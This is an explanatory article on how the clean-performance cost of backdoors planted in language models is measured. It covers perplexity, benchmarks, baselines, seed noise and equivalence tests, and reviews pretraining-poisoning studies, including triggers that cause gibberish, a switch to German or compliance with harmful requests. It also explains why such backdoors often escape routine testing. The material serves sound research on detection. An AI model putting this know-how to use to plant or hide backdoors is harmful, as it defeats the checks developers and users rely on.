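# Perplexity and benchmark costs of backdoors in generative language models

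## Backdoors, and how their cost to a language model is measured

A backdoor is a behaviour trained into an AI model that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. The trigger can be a string of characters, a topic or a situation. On input without the trigger ("clean" input), the model behaves like an ordinary one, or almost like one. The backdoor's clean cost is how much worse the model performs on clean input than it would have without the backdoor. Researchers have measured this cost in several ways, which can give different results for the same model.

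How much a backdoor degrades a model's ordinary performance affects whether it is detected. Developers test models on ordinary questions and can't test for a trigger they don't know about. Routine testing would reveal a backdoor that noticeably lowered scores on those questions, but could miss one that barely changed them. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) warn in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that standard testing and benchmarking might well miss one of the backdoors they planted. The size of the loss also matters for some arguments about deceptive AI that depend on a hidden disposition using up capability.

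### Language models and their training

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given "so long and thanks for", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including a high one to "all" and a very low one to "of". To generate text, a program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again. A classifier only picks one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" and "negative". Most backdoor terminology comes from work on classifiers, and Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, complain that it fits generative models badly. Accuracy is a much less obvious measure when the output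 is an essay than when it is a label.

Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token across billions or trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the web, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to make the correct token more likely. The error on each token is called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is near zero when that probability is close to one and grows as the probability falls. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but may well follow a question with more questions instead of answering it.

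Instruction tuning trains the base model further, again by next-token prediction, on a much smaller collection of instructions and suitable responses. Preference training then uses instructions with two responses each, one that a person or another model chose and one that they rejected, and trains the model to prefer responses like the chosen ones. Jurafsky and Martin add a fourth stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. "Fine-tuning" is the general word for further training of an existing model. Backdoors can enter during pretraining, instruction tuning or preference training. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) cite published attacks on all three stages in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

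### Poison, trigger and hidden behaviour

Attackers usually create a backdoor by data poisoning, which means planting training examples so that the trained model acquires a behaviour its developer did not want. In one harmless experiment, Souly and colleagues continued the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on data that included some text in which German follows a phrase of three made-up Latin words. Afterwards the model continued English prompts in English unless the phrase appeared, in which case it switched to German. The phrase is the trigger, the switch is the hidden behaviour and the planted text is the poison. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because anyone can check which language a text is in, and the result hardly depends on how capable the model is.

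Poisoning and backdoors overlap, but either can occur without the other. Some poisoning uses no trigger. Zhang and colleagues also trained models to favor one product over another, or to repeat a false claim about geography, for every user. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupt a share of the pretraining data to see how far general quality falls, without aiming at any particular backdoor. An attacker who controls the whole training procedure can install a backdoor by changing the training objective instead of the data. Researchers also build backdoored models to study how a model behaves when it follows one policy normally and another under a hidden condition.

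### Rates of hidden and normal behaviour

Most papers report how reliably the backdoor works before they report its cost. Suppose a tester gives the German-switching model three batches of 100 English prompts. With the trigger added, 97 continuations are in German, so the attack success rate is 97%. With a similar but wrong phrase added, 90 continuations stay in English, so the near-trigger accuracy is 90%. With nothing added, all 100 stay in English, so the clean accuracy is 100%. Near-trigger accuracy measures the backdoor's precision. If it is low, the backdoor also activates on inputs that merely resemble the trigger.

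Souly and colleagues use these definitions, but their "clean accuracy" is easy to misread because the term has a different meaning in work on classifiers, where it is the share of clean test items that the model labels correctly. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) likewise uses it for the model's performance on clean samples. In the German experiment, it is only the share of clean prompts on which the hidden behaviour does not appear. A model that answered every English question wrongly, in English, would score 100%. High clean accuracy of this kind doesn't show whether the model is as capable as it was before, so Souly and colleagues ran separate capability tests.

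Some papers report the share of clean inputs on which the hidden behaviour appears, rather than the share on which it doesn't. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark suite for attacks on generative models, gives this share as the attack success rate without the trigger, alongside the rate with it.

Fendley and colleagues would replace clean accuracy with a broader "clean performance metric", the average score of the backdoored model's outputs on clean test items. Researchers choose a scoring function suited to the task, such as accuracy, overlap with a reference summary, or perplexity, and can use several at once. This is sensible because a backdoor could leave a model's knowledge intact while making its prose worse. The meaning of "clean performance was preserved" therefore depends on which scoring function the researchers used.

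### Perplexity, in three senses

Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average loss per token. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, following the formula in Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left( -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}) \right)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to each token in view of the ones before it. Lower is better. The chapter *N-gram Language Models* in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook works through a language with only three words, "red", "blue" and "green", and the test text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of exactly 3 on this text, as though it were choosing blindly among three options every time. A second model gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each. Its loss is 0.223 on each "red" and 2.303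 on "blue", which averages to 0.639, and the exponential of 0.639 is about 1.89. The second model is badly surprised once and still comes out well ahead.

For a backdoored model the relevant text is clean and held out, meaning that it was not in the training data. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, explain why: test sentences that leak into training get artificially high probabilities, and the perplexity comes out too low. Halder and colleagues turn held-out perplexity into a clean cost by dividing:

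$$\Delta = \frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{poisoned}}}{\text{PPL}_{\text{clean}}} - 1$$

If the clean model has a perplexity of 10.0 and the poisoned one 10.2, $\Delta$ is 2%. For small differences, $\Delta$ nearly equals the gap in average loss (here 0.0198), so it is easy to compare papers that report losses with papers that report perplexities. Raw perplexities depend on how a model splits text into tokens, so they are comparable only between models that share a vocabulary, such as a backdoored model and its clean twin. Models from different papers often have different vocabularies.

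Held-out perplexity is sensitive because it reflects small changes in probability on every token of a large text. However, it does not directly measure how well a model performs the tasks people use it for. The textbook chapter notes that lower perplexity usually goes with better performance on real tasks but does not guarantee it, and advises testing the model on a real task wherever possible.

Papers on backdoors also measure the perplexity of text that the model has *produced*, to check whether the output is coherent. Zhang and colleagues, who trained models to emit gibberish on a trigger, scored each output with a separate judge model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and counted any perplexity above 100 as gibberish. Roughly, this means the judge assigned the average token a probability below 1%. Souly and colleagues planted the same sort of backdoor and measured how much output perplexity rose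 when they appended the trigger. They took a rise of more than 50 as a sign that the backdoor worked.

That rise comes from comparing a model with itself, so it measures attack success. Output perplexity measures clean cost only when a backdoored model is compared with a clean one, both running without the trigger. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison too. Even then, the measure is coarse. A fluent but false statement has a low perplexity, and with a cut-off at 100, a model whose typical output perplexity rose from 8 to 12 would show no change.

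A third use of perplexity is to measure how conspicuous the poisoned text is. In the sentence "The soup was excellent cf and the staff were kind", the planted trigger "cf" makes the sentence improbable, and removing it makes the sentence much more fluent. A defence called ONION, which Fendley and colleagues describe, looks for such words so that a developer can discard the suspicious input. Filters of this kind also raise false alarms, because real-world text is full of oddities. Attackers want their poisoned text to go unnoticed, and Zhao and colleagues list its perplexity, as computed by the small language model GPT-2, among the standard indicators of how inconspicuous an attack is.

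This last figure cannot measure clean cost, because it describes a piece of text and would be the same if nobody ever trained a model on it. Poisoned text that reads naturally might do a model far more harm than clumsy text. The two uses of perplexity are easy to confuse. Zhao and colleagues' survey lists it both as a score for generative tasks and, a few lines apart, as a gauge of poisoned samples, so a column headed "PPL" in a paper on backdoors needs checking to see which it reports.

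### The standard benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Six recur in work on backdoors.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law | 25% |
| HellaSwag | Pick which of four endings sensibly continues a description of an everyday scene | 25% |
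| ARC | Answer multiple-choice school science questions, in an Easy and a Challenge set | about 25% |
| PIQA | Pick the workable one of two ways to reach a practical goal, such as fixing or cleaning something | 50% |
| WinoGrande | Decide which of two nouns fills a blank, in sentences where word association is little help | 50% |
| MT-Bench | Hold 80 two-turn conversations on writing, reasoning, coding and other matters; a strong language model grades the replies from 1 to 10 | none |

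The guessing column matters because a model that already scores at chance can't be expected to do worse, so an unchanged score there is no evidence that a backdoor was harmless. For example, Pythia-6.9B gets about 23% on LogiQA, a four-option test of logical reasoning that Souly and colleagues included in their checks, which is no better than guessing. A test that is too easy for a model can hide a loss of ability just as well. Differences of a point or so may also be sampling noise.

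MT-Bench is the only benchmark in this list that tests whether a model can follow instructions and write a decent answer. The others require the model to choose an option, and the score can depend on how the tester extracts that choice. Some testers compare the probabilities the model gives to each option, while others have the model write a reply and use a program to find the letter of the chosen answer. Souly and colleagues used the second method on a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta. They attributed part of the drop in its scores to format, because the model had learned to answer in free prose and often failed to give a letter. That part of the drop reflects a change in behaviour rather than a loss of scientific knowledge.

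### Compared with what?

The cost of a backdoor is the difference between the backdoored model's score and a baseline score. Researchers use three kinds of baseline. The first is the same model's score before fine-tuning, which they measure themselves. The second is the score of a matched clean model, trained in the same way but without the poison. The third is a published score, copied from the developer's report or a leaderboard.

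The definitions in the literature do not settle which is right. Zhao and colleagues require a backdoored model to perform much like "an uncompromised counterpart", which could be either of the first two. Fendley and colleagues define clean performance against "the original model" and, a few lines later, against "a clean model". The choice can completely change the measured cost, as two invented models show. The scores are percentages on some benchmark, and a negative cost is an improvement.

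| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Published score of the starting model | 72 | 62 |
| Starting model, run by the researchers | 70 | 60 |
| Matched clean model (fine-tuned without poison) | 65 | 66 |
| Backdoored model (fine-tuned with poison) | 64 | 64 |
| **Cost against the published score** | 8 | −2 |
| **Cost against the starting model** | 6 | −4 |
| **Cost against the matched clean model** | 1 | 2 |

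Model A performs much worse than it did before fine-tuning, but almost all of the decline came from the fine-tuning itself, and the poison accounts for one point. Fine-tuning improved Model B overall, which hides the harm from the poison, even though that harm was twice as large as in Model A. Only a comparison with the matched clean model separates the effect of the poison from the other effects of training.

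Real results have the same problem. Li and colleagues compared their backdoored models only with the original ones, not with a clean fine-tuned model. One test measured how often a model complies with harmful requests when the trigger is absent. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rate was 21% in the original and between 27% and 38% after five different attacks, which looks like a side effect of the backdoor. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, it fell from 84% to between 51% and 62%. The backdoors may have made one model less safe and the other safer, but it seems at least as likely that fine-tuning would have changed both rates even without the poisoned data. Distinguishing these explanations requires a matched clean model. In one fine-tuning experiment by Souly and colleagues, which did include such a model, the poisoned model did worse than the original but better than its clean counterpart, so whether the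 backdoor appears to hurt or help performance depends on the baseline.

Comparing a backdoored model with published scores adds error, because laboratories differ in their prompt wording, software and scoring methods. When Souly and colleagues tested the original Pythia-6.9B again on LogiQA, it scored 23.0%, compared with the published 21.5%. That 1.5-point gap is larger than the one-point difference they found between their own scores for the original and backdoored models.

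Studies differ in how closely they match the poisoned model to a clean one. Halder and colleagues hold the architecture, the number of training tokens and the optimisation schedule fixed, which is about as strict as any study gets. But when the token count is fixed, each poisoned token replaces a clean one, so the measured change in performance includes the effect of losing that clean text as well as any harm from the poison. This hardly matters at very low poison rates, but it can matter a good deal in fine-tuning, where poisoned examples can make up a tenth of the data. The replacement may hurt or help the model. Souly and colleagues suspect that their poisoned model beat its clean counterpart because its training data were more varied.

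The matched clean model is also the most expensive baseline. Training a second model adds little to the cost of a short fine-tuning run, but it can double the cost of pretraining. Researchers can use this baseline to measure how much a backdoor harmed a model's performance, but someone who has downloaded a model and wonders whether to trust it has no clean version to test. They have only the model's scores and whatever its supplier has published, so the scores would give them reason for suspicion only if the backdoor worsened them by more than results ordinarily differ between laboratories.

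## How large a cost to expect, and how small a cost the tests can detect

Two short calculations roughly estimate how much a backdoor planted in pretraining should degrade a model's performance on clean inputs. Both estimates are far too small to detect with a benchmark, and smaller than the usual difference in loss between two clean models that differ only in the random choices made during training. An experiment can therefore set an upper bound on the degradation, but it can hardly show that there is none.

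### The cost of hedging

Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the training documents is poison. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that a clean document is $x$, and $Q(x)$ the probability that a poisoned one is. A random document from the whole collection is then $x$ with probability

$$M(x) = (1-\varepsilon)\,P(x) + \varepsilon\,Q(x)$$

An ideal learner, with unlimited data and capacity, would predict exactly $M$. Since $Q(x)$ cannot be negative, $M(x)$ is at least $(1-\varepsilon)P(x)$, and taking logarithms gives

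$$-\ln M(x) \;\le\; -\ln P(x) + \ln\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}$$

The left side is the ideal learner's total loss on the document. The term $-\ln P(x)$ is the loss of an ideal learner trained only on clean text. The poison therefore adds at most $\ln(1/(1-\varepsilon))$ nats to the loss on any clean document, where a nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms. At $\varepsilon$ = 0.1%, the rate Zhang and colleagues used, the bound is 0.0010005 nats per document. In a document of 1,000 tokens, that is about one millionth of a nat per token, enough to raise perplexity from 10 to 10.00001.

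The bound is so small because the learner only has to assign 0.1% of its probability to the document being poisoned. It does this once per document, regardless of the document's length or what the poison contains.

The bound applies to whole documents, so the loss on part of one can be much larger. If a trigger phrase occurs in every poisoned document and in one clean document in a billion, the ideal learner is almost certain after the phrase that the document is poisoned. It then gives the ordinary continuation about a millionth of the probability that a clean learner would. The total loss still stays within the bound, because the learner gave the phrase itself a million times the probability that a clean learner would have. Nearly all of the extra loss falls on text that contains the trigger, which does not count as clean input.

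### The cost of lost clean text

The clean text that poison displaces has a cost too. A formula by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, gives an estimate of it. The formula is usually called the Chinchilla formula, after the model they went on to build. For a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens, the final loss per token is about

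$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. If the model learns nothing useful from a share $\varepsilon$ of the tokens, $D$ shrinks to $(1-\varepsilon)D$, and for small $\varepsilon$ the loss rises by about $\varepsilon\beta B/D^{\beta}$.

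The published constants need some care. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published figure and fitted the formula again. They found two faults in the original fit. The paper had rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. A separate fit in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) uses C4, a different collection of web text. For 100 billion tokens and 0.1% poison, the four sets of constants give:

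| Constants | $B$ | $\beta$ | Data term (nats per token) | Added loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 410.7 | 0.28 | 0.342 | 0.000096 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 0.302 | 0.000086 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 2,085.4 | 0.3658 | 0.197 | 0.000072 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 1,488 | 0.3527 | 0.196 | 0.000069 |

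The values of $B$ differ fivefold, but a larger $B$ comes with a larger $\beta$, and the estimates all lie between 0.00007 and 0.0001 nats. This raises perplexity by at most 0.01%. The estimates are still about 70 to 100 times the hedging cost for 1,000-token documents, so on these figures the poison does harm mainly by displacing clean text. They are probably too high, since poisoned documents often contain a lot of normal text that the model can learn from.

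*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula matches the runs it was fitted to, but that its predictions for larger runs get worse as the gap in computing power grows. The range that Hoffmann and colleagues covered easily includes a run on 100 billion tokens, but not one on ten trillion.

### What the calculations leave out

Real models have limited capacity, and parameters that store a backdoor may be unavailable for other things. The Chinchilla formula can indicate the scale of this effect. If a backdoor used up 0.1% of a 7-billion-parameter model, or seven million parameters, the formula with the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues gives an added loss of about 0.00006 nats per token. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows how many parameters a backdoor occupies.

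The mixture bound also assumes that the learner has found the best possible predictions, but a real model takes only a limited number of training steps towards them. A batch with an unusually large share of poison could make the model worse in ways that later batches only partly correct.

The hidden behaviour may also interfere with the normal one. An ideal learner would keep them apart, but a real network uses the same parameters for both, so what it learns about triggered inputs can affect how it handles similar clean ones. Theoretical work has studied this in simpler models. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) bounds the clean error of a model trained on $n$ examples, one of which is poisoned. Part of the bound is the model's error on the whole mixture multiplied by $1/(1-1/n)$. This part resembles the mixture bound, and the multiplier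 is close to 1 when $n$ is large. The rest depends on how much the best predictor for the poisoned data differs from the best predictor for the clean data. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) finds that this kind of damage grows with the share of poisoned data and shrinks as the poisoned inputs move further from the clean ones, so a bizarre trigger should do less damage than an ordinary-looking one. These results are for classifiers and regression models and can't be used to estimate figures for a language model.

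Theory is weakest for fine-tuning, where poison can make up a tenth of the data. The mixture bound is then 0.105 nats per example, or about 0.0005 nats per token for a 200-token response, which is still small. But the bound assumes an ideal learner, which is a poor guide to a model trained briefly on a few thousand examples. The Chinchilla formula doesn't help either, because it describes models trained from scratch on text they mostly see once. Theory therefore gives good reason to expect that light poisoning in pretraining will barely raise the loss, but much less reason to expect the same of poisoning in fine-tuning.

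### Noise in the loss

To confirm the estimate for pretraining, a perplexity test would have to detect a difference of about 0.0001 nats. The main obstacle is that even two clean models have slightly different losses if they were trained with different random seeds. The seed is a number that fixes the initial parameters and the order of the data. The test text is a smaller obstacle, since both models can be scored on the same text and the text can be very long.

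Several groups have measured the spread:

- *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained 300-million-parameter models on 200 million tokens and found a standard deviation of 0.0082 nats across seeds.
- *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) found 0.0027 across five runs of a 50-million-parameter model on 6 billion tokens.
- *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three different samples of text. The standard deviation was between 0.0002 and 0.0032, depending on how many sequences the model processed at each step.

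Even the smallest of these standard deviations, 0.0002, is twice the expected cost of 0.0001. With that much variation, researchers would need about 70 clean runs and 70 poisoned ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the cost at the usual 5% significance level. With a standard deviation of 0.0027, they would need more than 11,000 of each.

Giving the clean and poisoned models the same seed may not help much. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, changing only the initial parameters or only the data order produced almost as much variation between runs as changing both. The paper cites earlier evidence that a very small disturbance can cause most of this variation. Swapping a few clean documents for poisoned ones is such a disturbance.

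A difference caused by the random seed can also be mistaken for an effect of poisoning. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared two runs of the same design with different seeds on the same test text. Their losses differed by 0.013 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.021). This difference was statistically significant, but it came only from the seed.

### Standard errors on benchmarks

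Benchmark scores are much noisier than loss, because each question usually yields only a right or wrong answer. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set that the authors might have written. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

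and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. This measures the luck of which questions went into the test. The luck of the training seed is a separate matter, for which Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, provide the most useful figures. They pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial parameters. The table sets their results beside standard errors for some plausible scores, all in percentage points.

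| Test | Questions | Score | Standard error | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 65% | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70% | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 77% | 1.0 | 0.41 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 55% | 1.5 | 0.80 |
| Sample of 100 questions | 100 | 50–80% | 4–5 | 2.15 |

The seed figure in the last row comes from COPA, a reasoning benchmark with 100 questions. The seed figure for MMLU comes from models that still scored close to chance. When Madaan and colleagues had the models choose between the answer texts instead of the letters A to D, the scores rose and the standard deviation fell to 0.22.

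A sample of 100 questions, the size of one test on a poisoned Llama model, has a 95% confidence interval that extends 8 to 10 points on either side of the score. A test that small could reveal a collapse in ability but not a modest decline. The formula for the interval also assumes that the questions are independent. Miller found that the true standard error on DROP, a test with many questions about each passage, was three times the one calculated under that assumption. The problem is milder on MT-Bench, where the 160 graded replies come in pairs from the same conversation and so give less information than 160 independent replies would.

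Tests in which the model writes its answer have another source of noise, because the same model can answer the same question differently each time. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on small mathematics tests and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Averaging over repeated answers reduces this noise, but not the noise from the choice of questions.

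### Comparing two models question by question

If a backdoored model and its clean counterpart were tested on different questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 1.4 times that of a single score, or 2.1 points on ARC-Challenge. The two models usually answer the same questions, so researchers can reduce this error by comparing their results question by question (a paired comparison).

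Suppose a clean model and its backdoored twin answer the same 1,000 questions:

| | Backdoored model right | Backdoored model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean model right** | 600 | 55 |
| **Clean model wrong** | 45 | 300 |

Suppose a clean model scores 65.5% and a backdoored model 64.5% on the same 1,000 questions. The 900 questions on which the models are both right or both wrong don't affect the difference. The clean model answers 55 of the other 100 correctly, which is no more evidence of a real difference than 55 heads in 100 tosses is evidence of a biased coin. McNemar's test uses this idea, and *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to language models. If two models are equally good overall and disagree on a share $f$ of $n$ questions, the standard error of the difference in their scores is $\sqrt{f/n}$. Here that is 1.0 percentage point,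 compared with 2.1 for an unpaired comparison.

Kübler and colleagues studied compressed models, which store their parameters less precisely to save memory. As with backdoors, the developer hopes that ordinary performance has hardly changed. By combining several benchmarks, Kübler and colleagues could confidently detect losses as small as 0.3 points. Their test needs the result for every question, so few papers on backdoors could match that sensitivity from their published averages.

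The paired results can also show changes that don't appear in the averages. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The two scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those 145 the models got different questions right. A backdoored model could likewise keep the same score while many of its answers change.

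Researchers can detect smaller changes by recording the probability a model gives to the correct answer, not only whether the model chose that answer. On ARC-Challenge, Madaan and colleagues found that this raised the ratio of the average score to the variation between seeds from 46 to 382. If a backdoor made a model slightly less sure of many correct answers, the effect would be visible in the probabilities at a much smaller size than it would need to change the accuracy.

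### One training run is not enough

A paired test can show that two particular models differ, but not that the poison caused the difference, because two clean models would differ as well. Based on the seed figures above, two clean 7-billion-parameter models would typically score about 1.1 points apart on ARC-Challenge. If there is only one model of each kind, a backdoored model scoring one point below the clean one is no evidence that the poison lowered the score.

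Changing the data for only the last 10% of training can move a single benchmark score by more than a point. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) took a 1.6-billion-parameter model that was 90% trained and finished it three times on different text. The resulting models scored 75.1, 73.9 and 73.8 on ARC-Easy, but their averages over ten benchmarks ranged only from 55.5 to 55.7. The average is therefore a much safer measure of how far a backdoor lowers scores than the worst single result, because choosing the worst of ten results after the fact would make almost any model look damaged.

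*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) examined ten seeds at each of five model sizes up to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was mostly stable, but two of the 50 runs were outliers with sudden spikes in their loss. If such a run served as the clean twin, the backdoor would seem to improve the model.

For fine-tuning, the seed may matter more than the sample of questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe, changing only the seed, and found that results varied between runs by roughly twice the error bar usually quoted. Fine-tuning takes little enough compute to repeat that there is little excuse for doing only one run.

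However, repeated runs do not replace the standard error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that they reuse the same questions, so they don't measure the noise from the choice of questions. One model might beat another by 52 to 50 on the same 100 questions in every run and still lose on a different 100.

### Showing that a cost is small

Papers often report that a backdoor caused "no significant difference". This means only that the study did not detect a drop in performance, and a study with low statistical power can miss a large one. Researchers making an unpaired comparison on ARC-Challenge would miss a true drop of two points about five times in six. With 100 questions and scores near 50%, they would miss a true drop of ten points about 70% of the time.

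An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that a difference is negligible. Researchers first set a margin, the largest difference they would call negligible. They then run two one-sided tests (TOST), one to see whether the data rule out a loss larger than the margin and the other to see whether they rule out a gain larger than it. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

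Take a backdoored model that scores exactly one point below its clean twin, with the two disagreeing on 10% of questions. The outcome depends on the size of the test:

| Test | 90% interval for the loss | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 2 points? | Smallest practical margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 to 1.4 | Yes | Yes | 0.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.5 to 2.5 | No | No | 2.3 |
| 100 questions | −4.2 to 6.2 | No | No | 7.9 |

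On MMLU the cost is real and small. The other two tests don't show whether there is a cost or whether any cost is small, although a paper could truthfully report "no significant difference" for either. The last column gives the smallest margin that a study would have an 80% chance of confirming if the true cost were zero. It follows from Singh's formula for the number of questions needed, $n \approx 6.18\,f/m^2$, where $m$ is the margin as a fraction. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. Models pretrained separately would probably disagree on more than 10% of questions, which would widen all of these intervals.

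The choice of margin matters as much as the test. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, found significant differences between four models' scores in the two languages but still declared the scores equivalent, because the gaps were at most 4.8 points and the margin was 10. A ten-point margin would be useless for testing a backdoor's effect on benchmark scores. Singh checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original and found none with a numerical margin declared in advance.

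To account for variation between training seeds, researchers have to apply the test to several clean and several poisoned training runs. With three of each, and the seed variation that Madaan and colleagues measured on ARC-Challenge, the 90% interval would extend about 1.4 points either side of the observed difference. That is narrow enough to confirm equivalence within two points on those questions if the clean and poisoned averages are close.

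The same method works on loss. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* compared ten pairs of model designs and found all ten equivalent within 0.03 nats per token, but only five within 0.02. A margin of 0.02 nats corresponds to a 2% rise in perplexity, about 200 times the rise that the Chinchilla formula predicts from poisoning 0.1% of the training data.

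## Experiments that poison pretraining data

At least five studies have planted backdoors during pretraining and then tested the models on clean inputs, and none found a clear loss of ability. However, most of their tests were far too coarse to detect a loss as small as the Chinchilla formula predicts, and some had no matched clean model for comparison.

Zhang and colleagues relied mainly on output perplexity, as did Souly and colleagues, who also ran benchmarks on one poisoned Pythia model. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) and *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier et al., 2025) compared the benchmark scores of poisoned and unpoisoned models trained from scratch. Only *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Cao, Huang et al., 2026) published held-out perplexities, and masked diffusion models work differently from most language models.

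| Study | Models | Poison | Clean baseline | Tests on clean input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 604M to 7B parameters | 0.1%, less in some runs | Unpoisoned models of each size | Share of gibberish replies; benchmarks, with scores for the unpoisoned models only |
| Souly and colleagues, from scratch | 600M to 13B | 100, 250 or 500 documents | None | Output perplexity, as a reference for the attack |
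| Souly and colleagues, Pythia | 6.9B | 5 of 143,000 training steps | The original Pythia | Eight benchmarks |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B | 0.1%, less in some runs | One unpoisoned model per size | Five benchmarks; a test of shell commands |
| Bouaziz and colleagues | 135M, 360M and 1.4B | Under 0.005% | One unpoisoned model per size | Six benchmarks |
| Cao and colleagues | 139M | 0.1% to 2.5% | Clean models with longer training | Held-out and output perplexity |

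In all five studies the researchers put the poison directly into the training data. A real attacker would have to post it online and hope that it survived crawling and filtering. Zhang and colleagues estimate that someone could poison up to 0.27% of the data for OLMo, an open family of language models, by editing Wikipedia alone. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, object that Wikipedia is a poor stand-in for the whole web. They instead studied public discussion interfaces on web pages and developed a method, HALFLIFE, to estimate how much planted text remains after crawling and curation. They conclude that poisoning through these interfaces is feasible. The survival rate also matters for the model's performance on clean inputs, because text that a filter removes can't harm the model.

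### Output perplexity without the trigger

Zhang and colleagues used OLMo's code and data to train models of five sizes on 100 billion tokens each, about 5% of the full OLMo dataset. They gave different models different kinds of poison. Three kinds installed a backdoor meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its prompt or comply with a harmful request when the trigger appeared. The researchers then put all the models through instruction tuning and preference training on clean data.

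To check for side effects, they gave the models with the gibberish backdoor ordinary instructions without the trigger. They counted replies with perplexity above 100 under the judge model and found no distinguishable difference between poisoned and clean models.

This is good evidence that the gibberish doesn't appear in ordinary use, but much weaker evidence about the quality of the replies. Because the hidden behaviour is itself gibberish, the count measures false activation, much like the "clean accuracy" in the German experiment. The check also covers only one of the three backdoors. The published figures for the other two cover only what the poisoned models did when the trigger was present.

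The gibberish backdoor worked about as well with 0.01% of the pretraining data poisoned as with 0.1%, and it survived the later training stages even at 0.001%. An attacker could therefore poison a tenth as much data with little loss of effect, which would also cut the expected harm from losing clean text to a tenth.

Souly and colleagues planted the same kind of backdoor with even less poisoned data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount of text. They ran each of the eight set-ups with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and used three seeds per combination, for a total of 72 models.

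The researchers trained all 72 models on poisoned data, so they had no matching clean model for comparison. They had each model continue 300 held-out prompts with and without the trigger, and reported how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the output. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. With 100, the backdoor failed.

This measure suits their question of how many documents an attacker needs, but it misses most of any harm to the model's output without the trigger. If the poison had raised the perplexity of all the model's output equally, with or without the trigger, the difference would not have changed.

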